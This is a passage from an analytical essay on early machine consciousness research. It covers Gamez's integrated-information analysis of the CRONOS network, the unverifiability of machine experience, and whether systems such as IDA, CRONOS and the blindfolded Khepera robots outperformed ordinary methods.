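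The disagreement resurfaced among neuroscientists in 2017 and 2018. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider proposed two ingredients for consciousness: making information globally available, as in the workspace theory, and monitoring one's own processing. They wrote that a machine with both "would behave as though it were conscious". Carter and colleagues objected that this left out subjective experience. They thought it more pertinent to ask "what would constitute successful demonstration of artificial consciousness?" (quoted by Rushby and Sanchez).

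The question was fair, and Dehaene's group could answer half of it. A machine's behaviour and internal mechanisms can show whether it has the two ingredients, but not, without further argument, that it experiences a colour. Rushby and Sanchez interpret the exchange as one side discussing functional consciousness and the other discussing phenomenal consciousness. More than fifteen years after Banbury, researchers were still arguing about what would count as success.

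### Which was worse, the missing definition or the missing test?

Defenders of the field could reply that it was too young for definitions. Gamez took this view in 2007, citing the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's judgement that the study of consciousness was still "pre-paradigmatic" and concluding that it was too soon to rule any line of research in or out. Rushby and Sanchez similarly suggest that, with so few opportunities for observation and experiment, it may be premature to expect any theory of consciousness to be one that an experiment could refute.

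The argument from youth works best if later definitions improve on earlier ones, and there is little sign that they did. Bringsjord's eleven axioms came fourteen years after Aleksander's five, and his list credits the earlier one only for planning. But the reply is right that research could go on without a definition, because it did. The claim that nothing accumulated is also too strong, since methods passed between groups that had their own ideas of what consciousness is. In 2000, Fredrik Linåker and Lars Niklasson published a technique for compressing a robot's stream of sensor and motor data into a few recurring "concepts", such as moving along a wall at a steady speed. Holland and Goodman used it in 2003 to give a robot an internal model, and Ziemke and two colleagues used it in 2005 to develop Ziemke's blindfolded robot further. Shanahan based a later workspace model on the simulations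 of Dehaene's group.

The groups could not compare their results. Holland, Ziemke and Shanahan all studied some form of inner rehearsal in experiments on simulated versions of the same small robot, the Khepera. Holland and Goodman reported that their internal model could control the robot accurately and detect anomalies. Ziemke's group found that imagined input produced much the same behaviour as real input. Shanahan showed that his robot, by rehearsing its options, chose more "pleasant" actions than it would have chosen by reacting directly. Each group succeeded by its own measure, but each had set its own task, so nobody could say which robot had the best imagination. Gamez reports no attempt to run one group's system on another's task.

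A common task would have been easy to set up and would not have required a definition of consciousness. For example, the groups could have measured how far a blindfolded robot gets before it hits something. Rushby and Sanchez argue that functional consciousness may need no test of its own, because people care about the abilities it brings and can observe those directly. Owen Holland suggested at the 2017 workshops that a full theory should state which components of a given type of system will show which characteristics, and under what circumstances. Two laboratories can check a statement like that even if they disagree about whether the system is conscious.

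This evidence suggests that the lack of a test did more harm than the lack of a definition, though not everywhere in the field. Dehaene's group had an external measure of success because it could compare its simulations with human subjects. For the minority who wanted to create real experience, no obstacle course could have shown whether they had succeeded.

There is less evidence that either lack reduced support for the field. Arrabales and colleagues called assessment a key problem, but they were offering a solution to it. The sources considered here mention no rejected proposals and no researchers who left because there was no definition. CRONOS is evidence against a loss of support, because its funder explicitly paid for work on machine consciousness when nobody agreed on what that was. The project does show how the lack of a test could affect the work itself. When Gamez described it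 in early 2007, the robot and its simulators were complete and the grant had about six months left. The team still had to develop the neural networks, set up the experiments and examine the systems for signs of consciousness-related characteristics.

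## The hard problem and results that could not be verified

The CRONOS team planned to finish by examining its systems for signs of consciousness, and David Gamez later did this for one of them, but he had no way to confirm what he found. According to the hard-problem explanation, nobody could have confirmed it, because real experience in a machine cannot be explained or verified, and this kept other scientists away.

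Nobody can explain why brain activity comes with experience, yet doctors can often tell whether a patient is conscious. Rushby and Sanchez cite a test inspired by integrated information theory that reliably distinguishes wakefulness, sleep and anaesthesia in people. So the hard problem alone does not prevent anyone from checking for consciousness, although there is a further obstacle with machines.

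### Why nobody could check a conscious machine

The argument runs as follows:

1. Experience is private, so we learn about other people's experience mainly from what they report.
2. An engineer can build a machine that reports experiences, whether or not it has any.
3. So a machine's reports, and the rest of its behaviour, do not settle whether it has experiences.
4. Its design would settle the matter only if we knew which designs produce experience, and what we know about that comes from humans and other animals.
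5. So nobody can check a claim to have built a machine that has experiences.

*I think, therefore…* (Evans-Pughe, 2009), a magazine article about CRONOS, illustrates why reports of internal states are unreliable evidence of consciousness. People can lie about their internal states. A car also has internal states that nobody can observe, and it signals them with blinking lights, but that is a poor reason to call it conscious.

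One objection is that we should hold machines to the standard we use for each other. Gamez cites the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued that once robots can reproduce most human behaviour we will have to attribute experience to them, since behaviour is our only guide. But we have more than behaviour to go on with other people. They have brains like ours and the same evolutionary history, so it would be odd if they behaved as we do and felt nothing.

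Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, give a careful version of the step about design. One example is trace conditioning, in which a person hears a tone and, after a pause, feels a puff of air in the eye. People learn to blink at the tone only if they are conscious of it, so this kind of learning looks like a sign of consciousness. But the experiments compare conscious and unconscious processing within people who are conscious, so they don't show what a system with no consciousness could do. A short program could store the tone and trigger the blink.

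To validate a sign of consciousness, a researcher would have to show that it is absent in systems that aren't conscious, but identifying such a system already requires a valid sign. Browning and Veit think that shared ancestry and similar nervous systems justify some confidence about animals, but machines have neither.

The argument does not show that conscious machines are impossible or that nobody will ever be able to recognise one. A well-supported theory of consciousness that applied beyond biology would undermine the step about design.

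It also doesn't apply to most of the field. MC1 work succeeds if a machine reports experiences as people do. In MC2, a researcher can measure whether a robot's imagination keeps it on course, and in MC3, anyone can inspect a program to see whether it has a global workspace. Testing whether the workspace explains human consciousness requires experiments on humans. The last three steps matter only in MC4, where the builder wants to know whether the machine itself feels anything.

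### One network and three theories

In his doctoral thesis, *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines*, Gamez (2008) tried to make MC4 more scientific by deriving exact predictions from existing theories. He studied a simulated neural network that controlled the eye of SIMNOS, the virtual version of the CRONOS robot. *Information integration based predictions about the conscious states* (Gamez, 2010) gives the network's size as about 18,000 neurons and 700,000 connections.

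The network had ten groups of neurons, with names such as Vision Input, Emotion and Inhibition. As the eye moved around, the network learned which movements brought which objects into view. When the eye landed on an object that the Emotion group treated as negative, the network shut off its vision and motor output and tried other movements "in imagination". Once it found a movement with a positive response, the inhibition lifted and the eye moved.

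The version of Giulio Tononi's theory that Gamez used equates the amount of consciousness with Φ. To find the Φ of a group of neurons, the analyst considers every way of dividing it in two and measures how strongly the two parts can affect each other. Φ is the value at the weakest division, which is chosen after correcting for the sizes of the parts. The group with the highest Φ is the "main complex", and everything outside it is unconscious.

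There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n neurons in two. For 91 neurons that is more than 10²⁷, so an exhaustive search was impossible. Gamez started from single neurons and added connected ones in search of a higher Φ, examined only some of the divisions, and limited the size of each group. Even so, analyzing the Inhibition group, which had only 25 neurons, took three and a half days.

For Aleksander's theory, Gamez relied on depiction, the axiom that Aleksander had come to emphasise. (Aleksander was also one of the thesis's examiners.) A depictive neuron responds to a combination of what the eye sees and where it is pointing. Gamez therefore measured how much information each neuron shared with the visual input and with the eye-position signals, and took the smaller figure. If he had added the two figures, a neuron with 1,000 units of visual information and 0.1 of eye position would have scored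 far higher than one with 10 of each, although the second is more depictive.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had proposed eleven constraints on conscious experience, three of which are enough for a minimal form: a coherent model of the world, a sense of the present, and "transparency", which means roughly that the system does not recognise its model as a model. Gamez used Φ to measure coherence. For a sense of the present, he required feedback connections, which can hold information over time. He left out transparency because he had no way to identify it directly.

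| Theory | Neurons predicted to be conscious when active | Measure of amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tononi | 91: all of Inhibition, most of Emotion, and a few from five other groups | Φ of 103 |
| Aleksander | Those in two groups, Red Sensorimotor and Blue Sensorimotor | Shared information, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
| Metzinger | Those whose highest-Φ group includes neurons from Motor Cortex, Emotion or Inhibition | Φ of that group |

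The predictions conflict. Tononi's and Aleksander's overlap only in a few neurons of Red Sensorimotor. Metzinger's covers much more of the network, because nearly all the neurons Gamez sampled had strong links to Inhibition or Motor Cortex. Gamez also noted that a pantheist would say the computer was conscious even when switched off, while John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose would deny that the network could ever be conscious.

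Part of this work could be checked. Gamez ran his search on small example networks for which Tononi and a colleague had published results, and it found all the groups with the highest Φ. But he turned off most of his shortcuts for that test. In the full analysis, some groups reached a Φ of 129 before they exceeded the size limit, so the 91 neurons may not have been the true main complex. Another researcher with a faster computer could settle whether they were.

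No computer could settle whether those neurons were conscious. Evans-Pughe reports that Gamez's figures could not show how conscious the network was in absolute terms, because nobody had calibrated them on waking people. Without a waking person's score for comparison, a Φ of 103 could mean a great deal of consciousness or very little. Calibration would also have tested the theories, because people can report what they experience. If Φ remained just as high under anaesthesia, for instance, that would be evidence against Tononi's theory.

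Gamez cites a 2007 experiment in which Lee and colleagues recorded electrical activity at eight sites on people's heads and found more integration in one frequency band when the people were conscious. But a figure from eight electrodes is not comparable with one from thousands of simulated neurons. Anil Seth and colleagues had shown that Φ depends on how the observer chooses to describe a system, and that Φ for two coupled oscillators could take any value, even infinity, depending on the units. Calculating Φ neuron by neuron for a human brain was not feasible.

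Even a good calibration would have tested the theories only in humans. Applying them to a simulated network would have required assuming that what matters in a brain also matters in a computer. Tononi later rejected that assumption for conventional computers. On his theory, the number of conscious neurons in the network therefore fell from 91 to zero, although nobody had observed anything new about it.

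### Would a simulation feel anything?

Geraint Rees, a neuroscientist at University College London, told Evans-Pughe that supercomputers simulate the weather in great detail but nobody thinks the weather is inside them. He asked why a computer running a model of consciousness should be conscious, though he did not rule it out. Rushby and Sanchez make the same objection using simulations of the cosmos, which can help astronomers study the universe's missing mass but have no mass themselves.

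Whether these comparisons work depends on what experience is. A simulated storm does not make anything wet, but a simulated pocket calculator gives real answers, because calculating consists of going through the right steps. The objection succeeds if experience is a physical product, like rain, but fails if experience consists of processing information in a certain way. The comparisons therefore cannot settle the issue without assuming an answer to it.

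Rushby and Sanchez accept that functional consciousness is more like calculation than weather. If it gives a system new abilities, a robot can gain them by running a simulation of it as part of its software. The weather comparison is therefore no reason to abandon MC1, MC2 or MC3.

Gamez makes a similar reply to Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person answers messages in Chinese by following rules without understanding a word. Searle concludes that a computer running a program understands nothing either. Gamez answers that brains and computers are both physical systems, and that nobody knows which properties of the brain produce consciousness, so computers can't be assumed to lack them. This defends only the possibility of a conscious machine. A builder would still have no way to confirm that a particular machine was conscious.

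His four replies to the hard problem likewise give reasons to continue the research but no way to test its results. He suggests that building models might help solve the problem, and that consciousness might emerge in a machine whose builders did not understand the cause. He adds that the question will arise for patients anyway if surgeons one day replace parts of the brain with silicon, and that if we can never determine whether a machine is conscious, we may have to acknowledge that it could be.

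Manzotti and Chella accused theories of consciousness of an "intermediate level fallacy". As Rushby and Sanchez summarise it, each theory identifies a biological or functional mechanism and asserts that it produces consciousness, without explaining how. Gamez's three theories illustrate the problem. A reader can understand exactly how Φ works and still wonder why a system with a high value should feel anything.

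This criticism applies to theories of the human brain as much as to robots, so it cannot by itself explain why research on robots did worse. It still carries some weight as an admission, because Chella had made such a link himself in 2006, when he and Irene Macaluso connected real experience with the way their museum-guide robot, Cicerobot, compared expected images with actual ones.

Igor Aleksander's Imperial College London staff page, *Emeritus Professor Igor Aleksander, FREng*, includes a related complaint. He holds that most claims to machine consciousness rest on algorithms, which differ in kind from the dynamic events in a brain and don't explain the mechanisms of consciousness. He wanted to replace them with dynamic neural systems, but Manzotti and Chella's question would apply to those too.

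Seth responded in *The Strength of Weak Artificial Consciousness* (2009) by defending a more modest goal, which was to build models that help explain consciousness without being conscious themselves. Such a model can show why a particular kind of brain activity goes with a particular property of experience, for example that each conscious scene is unified yet different from countless others.

Seth and colleagues had already proposed a measure, causal density, that researchers could apply to both brains and models. It is the number of significant causal interactions in a network divided by the number of possible directed links between its elements, or α/(n(n − 1)), where α is the number of significant interactions and n is the number of elements. Researchers can compute it for a model without taking a view on whether the model feels anything. Owen Holland's call for checkable statements about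 what a system's components do belongs to the same modest programme.

Seth's defence works for anyone whose aim is to understand natural consciousness. But under it, success no longer means building a conscious machine, the goal that had attracted some of the field's researchers and much of its audience.

### The charge of pseudoscience

In *Machine Consciousness as Pseudoscience*, Garrido-Merchán (2024) uses the verification argument against the whole field. He lists seventeen arguments, from the Chinese Room to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. His central argument is that scientists support a hypothesis by refuting its opposite, and no observation could refute the hypothesis that a given machine has no experience. He concludes that research on conscious machines is pseudoscience, because it claims to be science but is not.

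This objection is fair against an outright claim to have built a machine that feels. Garrido-Merchán writes that the robot projects in Gamez's surveys "assert to have replicated consciousness directly in machines and robots", and names CRONOS, Cog and CyberChild among them, but Gamez's 2008 review reports no such assertion. Cog was a humanoid robot whose builders did not explicitly present it as machine consciousness. Cotterill was still working on CyberChild's hippocampus in December 2006, and the CRONOS team had not yet examined its systems.

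Garrido-Merchán also grants that science can study access consciousness, which is close to what the field called functional consciousness, and he puts MC1 to MC3 under that heading. By his own account, then, most of the field was working on something science can study. He objects that its researchers confused this with experience, but many of them explicitly distinguished the two.

His further claim, that no computer could be conscious, is weaker. He argues that computers only execute algorithms, while consciousness is the pure observation of mental states, not an algorithm. The second premise comes from his own definition of consciousness, which anyone who thinks experience is a kind of information processing would reject.

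He also appeals to Ockham's razor, arguing that it is simpler to suppose that experience does not arise in machines. The same reasoning would allow him to deny experience to everyone but himself. And if no observation bears on the question, his denial is as untestable as the claim he attacks. He concludes that we are maximally uncertain about conscious machines, which is a reason to suspend judgement rather than call them a myth.

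The paper appeared in 2024, so it cannot have kept anyone out of the field before 2020. But it shows that a critic can read a review full of careful disclaimers and still conclude that the projects claimed success.

### What the builders claimed

Gamez recorded what most of the projects in his review said or implied about real experience. If we leave out designs that nobody had started to build and a few minor simulations, there are sixteen systems:

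| Builders' position on real experience | Systems |
|---|---|
| Linked the system to it | Cicerobot; Aleksander's neural simulations, on the assumption that his axioms are right |
| Aimed at it, or hoped for it in a finished version | CyberChild; CRONOS; Haikonen's architecture |
| Doubted it, disclaimed it or left it open | IDA; Holland and Goodman's robot; Shanahan's first workspace robot; Lee McCauley's network based on the global workspace; Luc Steels's talking robot heads |
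| No claim reported | Cog; Dehaene's simulations; Ziemke's blindfolded robot; its successor; Shanahan's second workspace model; Samsonovich and DeJong's virtual robot |

Only two of the sixteen come with anything close to a claim of real experience, and one of those depends on a theory its author called preliminary. Another three were attempts to achieve it. Rushby and Sanchez say that existing attempts did not expect to achieve strong machine consciousness, which is true of most, though not all. The verification argument was no obstacle to what the builders of the other eleven set out to show. As an account of what held back the work itself, the explanation therefore fails the presence test for most of the field.

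The hard problem might still have harmed the field's reputation. If it did, projects that avoided claims about experience should have done better, but the record is mixed. Dehaene's group made no such claims and published its simulations in leading scientific journals, but it also had data from human subjects, which would have helped in any case. Cog's builders also made no such claims, and their project effectively stopped after its separate abilities began to interfere with one another. CRONOS openly aimed at real experience and still won its grant. For his next project, Holland shifted the emphasis from consciousness to the control of movement, though he intended to return to consciousness later.

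Avoiding the claim did not always prevent the criticism. Carter and colleagues criticized the purely functional proposal by Dehaene, Lau and Kouider for leaving out experience. That exchange came at the very end of the period and concerned an argument about future machines, so it shows only that functional work could attract the objection.

The best evidence that the subject itself put people off comes from the neighbouring field of consciousness science. Browning and Veit cite a 2018 survey by Matthias Michel and colleagues, in which consciousness researchers reported more trouble getting grants and jobs than their colleagues did, especially if they were neuroscientists. Neuroscientists rated consciousness research as less rigorous than other parts of their discipline. But they rated social neuroscience as even less rigorous, and still thought it more likely than consciousness research to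 attract jobs and funding.

Browning and Veit infer that the trouble comes from how people understand consciousness, not just from doubts about rigour. People who proposed building a conscious robot may have met the same reluctance. But the survey was informal and covered people who study consciousness in general, a field that grew despite the hard problem.

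## What the machines could do

According to the weak-demonstrations explanation, machine consciousness research stayed marginal because it never produced a machine that did something impressive. Its robots and programs did little that ordinary ones could not do equally well, so nobody outside the field had a reason to adopt them. An impressive machine might have drawn attention even from scientists who found the subject awkward.

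Whether that is fair depends on how well an ordinary machine could have done the same task. If one robot crosses a room by imagining the route, and another crosses it just as well without imagination, the first robot's imagination works but may be of no use.

### IDA and the Navy's sailors

Stan Franklin's group built IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent) to do the work of the US Navy's detailers, the roughly 280 people who find each sailor a new post at the end of a tour of duty. A detailer has to follow about sixty Navy policies, fill vacancies, hold down moving costs and, if possible, get the sailor to agree. Franklin's 2003 case study, *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work*, describes how IDA did this by email.

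The program was "conscious" only in a technical sense. Franklin, in *"Conscious" Software Agents*, uses the word to mean that IDA implements global workspace theory. It consisted largely of codelets, small pieces of code that each do one job, and it ran through the following cycle:

1. New information, such as the content of an email or a sailor's record, enters a working memory.
2. An attention codelet watches the memory for one particular kind of situation. When that situation occurs, the codelet gathers the few codelets that carry the relevant information into a coalition.
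3. Coalitions compete for the "spotlight" on the strength of their activation, a number that represents how urgent or relevant they are.
4. IDA broadcasts the winning coalition's contents to all the other codelets.
5. Some codelets respond by preparing possible actions and adding to their activation. Actions also gain activation from IDA's built-in drives and from each other. IDA carries out the one with the most activation, provided it exceeds a threshold and its preconditions hold.
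6. The action usually writes something new into the working memory, and the cycle starts again.

A single request took many cycles. Suppose an aircraft technician asks for a post on the West Coast. IDA searches the list of vacancies for jobs that meet the fixed requirements, then scores each job on the resulting short list with a weighted sum:

fitness = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures how well the job does on one issue, such as moving costs, and each w is that issue's importance. IDA ran a full cycle for each value, bringing it into the spotlight and writing the next one into memory.

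Starting with the best job, IDA then worked out when the sailor would arrive after leave, travel and any training. The "gap" was the number of months by which that date fell outside the job's arrival window. If the gap was too large, IDA tried another departure date or eventually dropped the job.

For the final choice, Franklin borrowed an idea from William James, who had suggested that people act on an idea unless an opposing one comes to mind. One codelet proposed a job, and if no other codelet objected or proposed a different job within a set time, IDA offered it to the sailor. To keep two codelets from proposing different jobs forever, Franklin's group made each repeated proposal weaker and gradually shortened the time allowed for objections.

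An ordinary program could have done most of this without a workspace by running the same search, computing the same scores, checking the same dates and emailing the best offer. Franklin himself calls the scoring method "standard operations research". The proposals and objections amount to a second round of weighing, since the codelets give different weights to cost, fitness and the gap. A programmer might have achieved much the same by adjusting the weights in the first round.

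An ordinary method might even have done better, because IDA handled one sailor at a time while the Navy had many posts to fill. Suppose Adams scores 0.9 for a post in San Diego and 0.8 for one in Norfolk, while Baker scores 0.8 for San Diego and 0.2 for Norfolk. A program that assigns Adams first would send him to San Diego and leave Baker with Norfolk, for a total score of 1.1. A standard assignment algorithm would consider both sailors together and swap their posts, for a total of 1.6.

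IDA's correspondence was more impressive. A sailor could turn down an offer, request a particular base or ask to wait for the next list of vacancies, and IDA would work out the context and reply with reasons. A negotiation might take half a dozen messages. IDA handled the messages by matching their surface features against a few dozen message types, which was enough for such a narrow subject.

Franklin reported that IDA could do everything a detailer did except write the final orders, but he had no exchanges with real job-seekers to support this. The original plan was to adapt IDA for each "community" of sailors with similar jobs, usually 500 to 2,500 people. Two years into the five-year project, the Navy switched to a design that would give a separate software agent to every command and to each of more than 300,000 sailors. Franklin's group finished IDA as a source of technology for the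 new system and tested it with detailers playing sailors. The case study describes typical exchanges but gives no figures for how often IDA understood a message or chose the job a detailer would have chosen.

IDA stayed out of service because the Navy changed its plans, not because a trial failed. Franklin does not explain the change. He thought the same technology could, with more knowledge added, automate the work of travel agents, insurance agents and bank loan officers. The Navy still had detailers when it later prototyped a website where sailors would post profiles and commands would pick the candidates who interested them. According to the trade publication Maritime Professional, sailors would see the same openings as their detailer.

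### CRONOS and its simulated double

Owen Holland originally planned to start with a simple robot. In *(Autonomous robots) + (Dynamic environment) + (Intelligent control) = Consciousness?*, he and Goodman proposed putting it in a simple environment and then making the environment more challenging, so that the robot would have to become more intelligent. The CRONOS project instead began with a human-sized body that had artificial bones, muscles and tendons.

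The team had a theoretical reason for this. *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* starts from the psychologist Kenneth Craik's suggestion, made more than sixty years earlier, that an organism could behave intelligently by using a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions. The paper argues for two models, one of the world and one of the agent, with possible actions represented as interactions between them. Holland later pointed out that an agent's body changes slowly, if at all, while its surroundings can change quickly. Evans-Pughe reports that the team thought it vital for the robot's internal model to resemble a human one, which required a humanlike body.

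The simulated robot, SIMNOS, would serve as the model of the agent. The plan, as Gamez describes it, had four steps:

1. CRONOS looks around with its camera eye, and software works out the layout of its surroundings and its own position in them.
2. This information updates SIMNOS and the virtual world around it.
3. With the real body still, SIMNOS tries out possible actions in the virtual world.
4. CRONOS carries out the action that the system selects.

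Before the team could test a theory of consciousness, it had to build the robot, the simulation, the vision system that connected them, and some way of using the simulation to make decisions, and get them all working. Holland told Evans-Pughe that most of the time went on this infrastructure, and that the team had only just reached the experimental stage a year after the project officially ended in July 2007.

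The test was also loosely defined. Holland said they had hoped to "turn it loose" and see what it did and what it preferred doing. That is a reasonable way to explore a new machine, but it doesn't define what result would count against the theory, and it includes no second robot for comparison.

In 2009, Holland still had to get CRONOS to move around freely while SIMNOS evaluated alternatives. After that, he expected "another mountain of engineering work" on how SIMNOS represented itself. He thought memory for past episodes would be particularly important. His student Hugo Marques continued the work on imagination. At SRI's 2017 workshops, Holland said the system still lacked language, inner speech and autobiographical memory.

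Even if everything in CRONOS had worked, control engineers would have recognised its method, because they already used controllers that predict the results of an action with a model. Holland and Goodman had taken their theory partly from that practice. They reasoned that the most intelligent animals must have such controllers, and that something in the structure of these controllers might make consciousness possible. An ordinary robot with a model-based controller would therefore already contain the part they thought important. To show that CRONOS had something extra, they would have needed to separate the effect of a humanlike self-model from that of any reasonably good model.

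### Driving blindfolded

The simulated Khepera robots avoided the infrastructure problem because a small robot in a simple arena needs very little infrastructure. Ziemke's robot, for example, only had to keep steering by its own predictions after it lost its sensor input.

Gamez reports that the blindfolded robot behaved very much as it did with its sensors on, although the activity inside its network was very different. His review gives no figures for how far the robot drove, how closely the two paths matched or how often it hit anything.

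Gamez concludes that the experiment showed how a cognitive characteristic associated with consciousness could improve a robot's performance. Showing this would require a comparison with a blindfolded robot that made no predictions. Such a robot could keep using its last real reading, or replay the motor commands from an earlier sighted run. In a simulation with little random variation, replaying the commands might work nearly as well as making predictions, at least from the same starting point. A fairer test would start both robots somewhere new.

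A blindfolded robot also has no real readings to correct its mistakes with. If each step turned it one degree too far to the left, it would face sideways after ninety steps. A general statement that the behaviour was similar omits the interesting measurement, which is how long imagination stays useful before such errors ruin it.

Stening, Jacobsson and Ziemke then had a robot predict whole stretches of experience. The robot followed the wall on its right, and Linåker and Niklasson's technique reduced the trip to "concepts", perhaps something like "wall on the right, moving forward, forty times; corner, turning, five times". A network learned to predict when the next concept would arrive. The researchers could run the network through a route while the robot stood still by feeding its predictions back into it, and they plotted the result as a picture of what the robot was "imagining".

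Holland and Goodman used the same compression method to draw the map stored inside their own simulated Khepera. Their robot already had programs for following walls and avoiding obstacles, and the internal model learned by recording what these programs did. When the model later controlled the robot accurately, it matched an ability the robot already had. The model's ability to cope with incomplete data and detect anomalies was a better argument for having one. But a robot with an ordinary stored map can also detect an anomaly by comparing what it expects to sense with what it actually senses.

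These experiments were good for studying internal models because researchers could easily inspect everything inside such a simple robot. They were less likely to impress a roboticist who wanted a better way to drive a robot.

### Five other systems

| System | What its builders wanted to show or find | Result | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicerobot | A robot can perceive and plan by using an internal simulation | Worked as a guide in a museum | Chella still used it as his working example in 2017, and planned to continue with a Pepper robot |
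| Shanahan's workspace robot | Rehearsing actions in a global workspace can guide behaviour | Chose more "pleasant" actions than its reactive part would have | A later version in simulated neurons had no external behaviour |
| Cog | A humanoid robot can acquire human abilities, starting from built-in reflexes | Showed many separate abilities, which interfered when active together | Had effectively stopped by 2007 |
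| CyberChild | Which neural processes go with consciousness | Could lift a bottle and control its bladder; no finding about consciousness | Still in development in December 2006 |
| Haikonen's architecture | One neural system can combine perception, emotion, imagination and inner speech | No working results in Gamez's review | Under construction in 2007, with the amount completed unclear |

Of these five, Cicerobot came closest to everyday use. It guided visitors in the Archaeological Museum of Agrigento, a less predictable place than a simulated arena. When its camera images differed from the expected ones, it corrected its internal 3D simulation. Mobile robots ordinarily track their position in a similar way, by predicting a sensor reading and correcting their estimate when the prediction is wrong. Cicerobot also had a laser rangefinder and sonar, so it could probably have given the tour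 without the image simulation.

Shanahan's robot had a camera and a small set of actions, and he trained it to like some coloured cylinders and dislike others. Its lower loop reacted immediately to camera input, while its upper loop rehearsed possible actions. With so few actions, a short program could have predicted the result of each one and chosen the best.

Cog had a different problem. Its builders developed abilities such as joint attention and arm movement as partly separate projects. When several ran together, they competed for the same motors and affected each other through the outside world. An arm might move into view and distract the vision system from the object the arm was reaching for. Global workspace theory describes one way of coordinating many parallel processes, so a robot like Cog would have been a useful place to try it. Gamez mentions no such attempt, and a workspace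 might not have prevented the physical interference.

CyberChild, a simulated infant, died if its blood glucose fell to zero, so its survival depended on telling a human operator what it needed. A few lines of code could have alerted the operator when glucose was low. Cotterill was looking for something harder, such as a change in how the infant communicated that he could trace to activity in its simulated brain areas, each of which contained only twenty neuronal units. Haikonen's design included an analogue of pain that would make the machine withdraw from damage and redirect its attention, but there was not yet a finished system for comparison.

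### Did the "conscious" part make a difference?

Researchers could usefully run the same machine with and without its supposedly conscious part, or compare it with a good machine that never had such a part.

Luc Steels came closest to the first comparison. Two robotic heads watched a scene, and one described an object for the other to guess. They easily developed a shared vocabulary, but not a grammar. Steels then made the speaker apply its language system to its own sentences, either before it sent them or after the listener failed to understand. With this addition, the heads developed a case grammar, which marks who does what to whom. Steels treats the addition as a model of inner speech, but an engineer with no interest in consciousness could use it just to check a program's output.

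Shanahan's robot also did better with its upper loop than it would have without it. But the upper loop added both a forecast of consequences and a global workspace, and the forecast alone may have produced the improvement. To find out, he would have had to compare the robot with one that made the same forecasts without the workspace's competition and broadcast.

Dehaene's group modelled the Stroop task, in which people have to name the ink colour of a word that names a different colour. The conflict between the colours made the task difficult, and their simulation needed its workspace to handle it. The group wanted to explain why people find the task hard and what their brains do during it, so it does not count against the simulation that an ordinary program could have reported the ink colour easily.

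None of the results in Gamez's review comes from the second kind of comparison, which tests a machine against an ordinary alternative. This is understandable, since someone building a model of imagination wants to know whether the model works and may not care whether another method drives the robot better. In some systems, the relevant part was also hard to remove. If Franklin had switched off IDA's broadcasts, most of the program would have stopped working, which would show only that he had designed it to depend on them.

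IDA's task was also a poor test of Baars's idea that consciousness is for handling situations without a ready routine. Franklin writes that most of IDA's thinking involved "routine tasks with novel content". A better experiment would have given IDA and a conventional program requests that neither was designed to handle, and measured which recovered more often.

There is a more general reason to doubt that the "conscious" machine would have won. Rushby and Sanchez point out that technology may achieve by other methods what consciousness does in people, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. In their example, a robot could catch a ball by calculating its whole trajectory, but it could also follow a simple rule of thumb and move so that the ball's apparent horizontal and vertical speeds stay in a constant ratio.

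Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who spoke at the SRI workshops, argued that something like conscious attention directs learning towards the current task, and that a machine needs it only if it has to learn and cannot learn fast enough to keep up with relevant changes around it. A small arena where little changes would therefore be the wrong place to look for an advantage. The museum was more promising, but Gamez reports no comparison between Cicerobot and a guide robot without its simulation.

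### Why the results stayed modest

At one of the SRI workshops in 2017, Holland blamed the theories. He described machine consciousness as an engineering discipline that depended on consciousness science for its designs. The checkable statements he wanted from a full theory had this form:

*In a system of type W, components X will show characteristics Y under circumstances Z.*

For Ziemke's robot, W is the two-module network, X is the prediction module, Y is steering much as it does with its sensors on, and Z is the loss of sensor input. This description is specific enough to build and test, although Y is not yet a characteristic of consciousness. For human consciousness, Holland thought that we know one example of W, the brain, but that X, Y and Z remain open. He found even predictive processing, the newer theory that the brain constantly predicts its input, too vague to build from.

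IDA supports his diagnosis. Franklin lists twelve modules and links only two of them, "consciousness" and action selection, directly to Baars's global workspace theory. A third, voluntary action, comes from James by way of Baars. The group had to find other sources for memory, perception and language, and even for the mechanism behind the spotlight. The rules that prevented endless conflict between codelets were another practical addition. When such a program works, it is hard to know how much of its success is due to the theory.

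But vague theories do not explain all of these problems. CRONOS was late because the team had to build so much equipment, and Cog's team had difficulty making finished parts work together. Aleksander and Haikonen were engineers who designed their own architectures, yet Gamez calls Aleksander's simulations "minimal implementations" of his axioms, and Haikonen's system was unfinished. Engineers also have some reason to blame the theorists whose designs they build.

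Rushby and Sanchez doubted that complex robots had added much to the experiments, and noted that the robots certainly made the engineering harder. For the basic question of whether an internal model helps a robot choose its actions, they seem right, since Holland and Goodman had already studied it with a simulated Khepera. But a simulated arena contains only the difficulties that its programmer thought to include. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who led the Cog project, had argued in 1991 that researchers should build complete systems and test them in the real world at every step, because with anything less they could easily fool themselves.

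By 2017 Holland wanted to combine simulation with physical robots. He had found experiments with several real robots too slow and inflexible, and proposed using virtual agents in an accurate copy of a real environment. Researchers could run many copies faster than real time, record everything that happened inside them, and repeat selected experiments with matching physical robots. This would also have made the missing comparisons much easier, since researchers could run a thousand agents with a self-model and a thousand without.

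### Did weak results cost the field attention?

Other AI research produced more striking results than machine consciousness research did. Rushby and Sanchez recall that every entrant in DARPA's first desert race for driverless cars crashed or failed, yet by 2018 driverless cars were on public streets in limited conditions, and computers had beaten human experts at Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. When Gamez spoke at the SRI workshops, one of his examples of MC1, machines with seemingly conscious behaviour, was IBM's Watson, the *Jeopardy!* winner. Watson came from outside machine consciousness research and was not presented as conscious.

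There is some direct evidence that modest results put people off, since *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?* listed them among several reasons why machine learning researchers ignored the subject. IDA fits the explanation less well. The Navy abandoned its plan to deploy IDA but still intended to use the technology in the replacement, which suggests that it saw some value in the demonstration.

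What happened after CRONOS shows that other groups were willing to take up work from a machine consciousness project when it gave them something they could use. Holland told Evans-Pughe that the robot's body had been unexpectedly successful, and compared this to discovering Teflon for frying pans while sending a rocket to the Moon. Rob Knight, who had built the robot, started a robotics company in France, and the Technical University of Munich began building a copy. Holland's next project, ECCEROBOT, kept the internal modelling for its work on movement.

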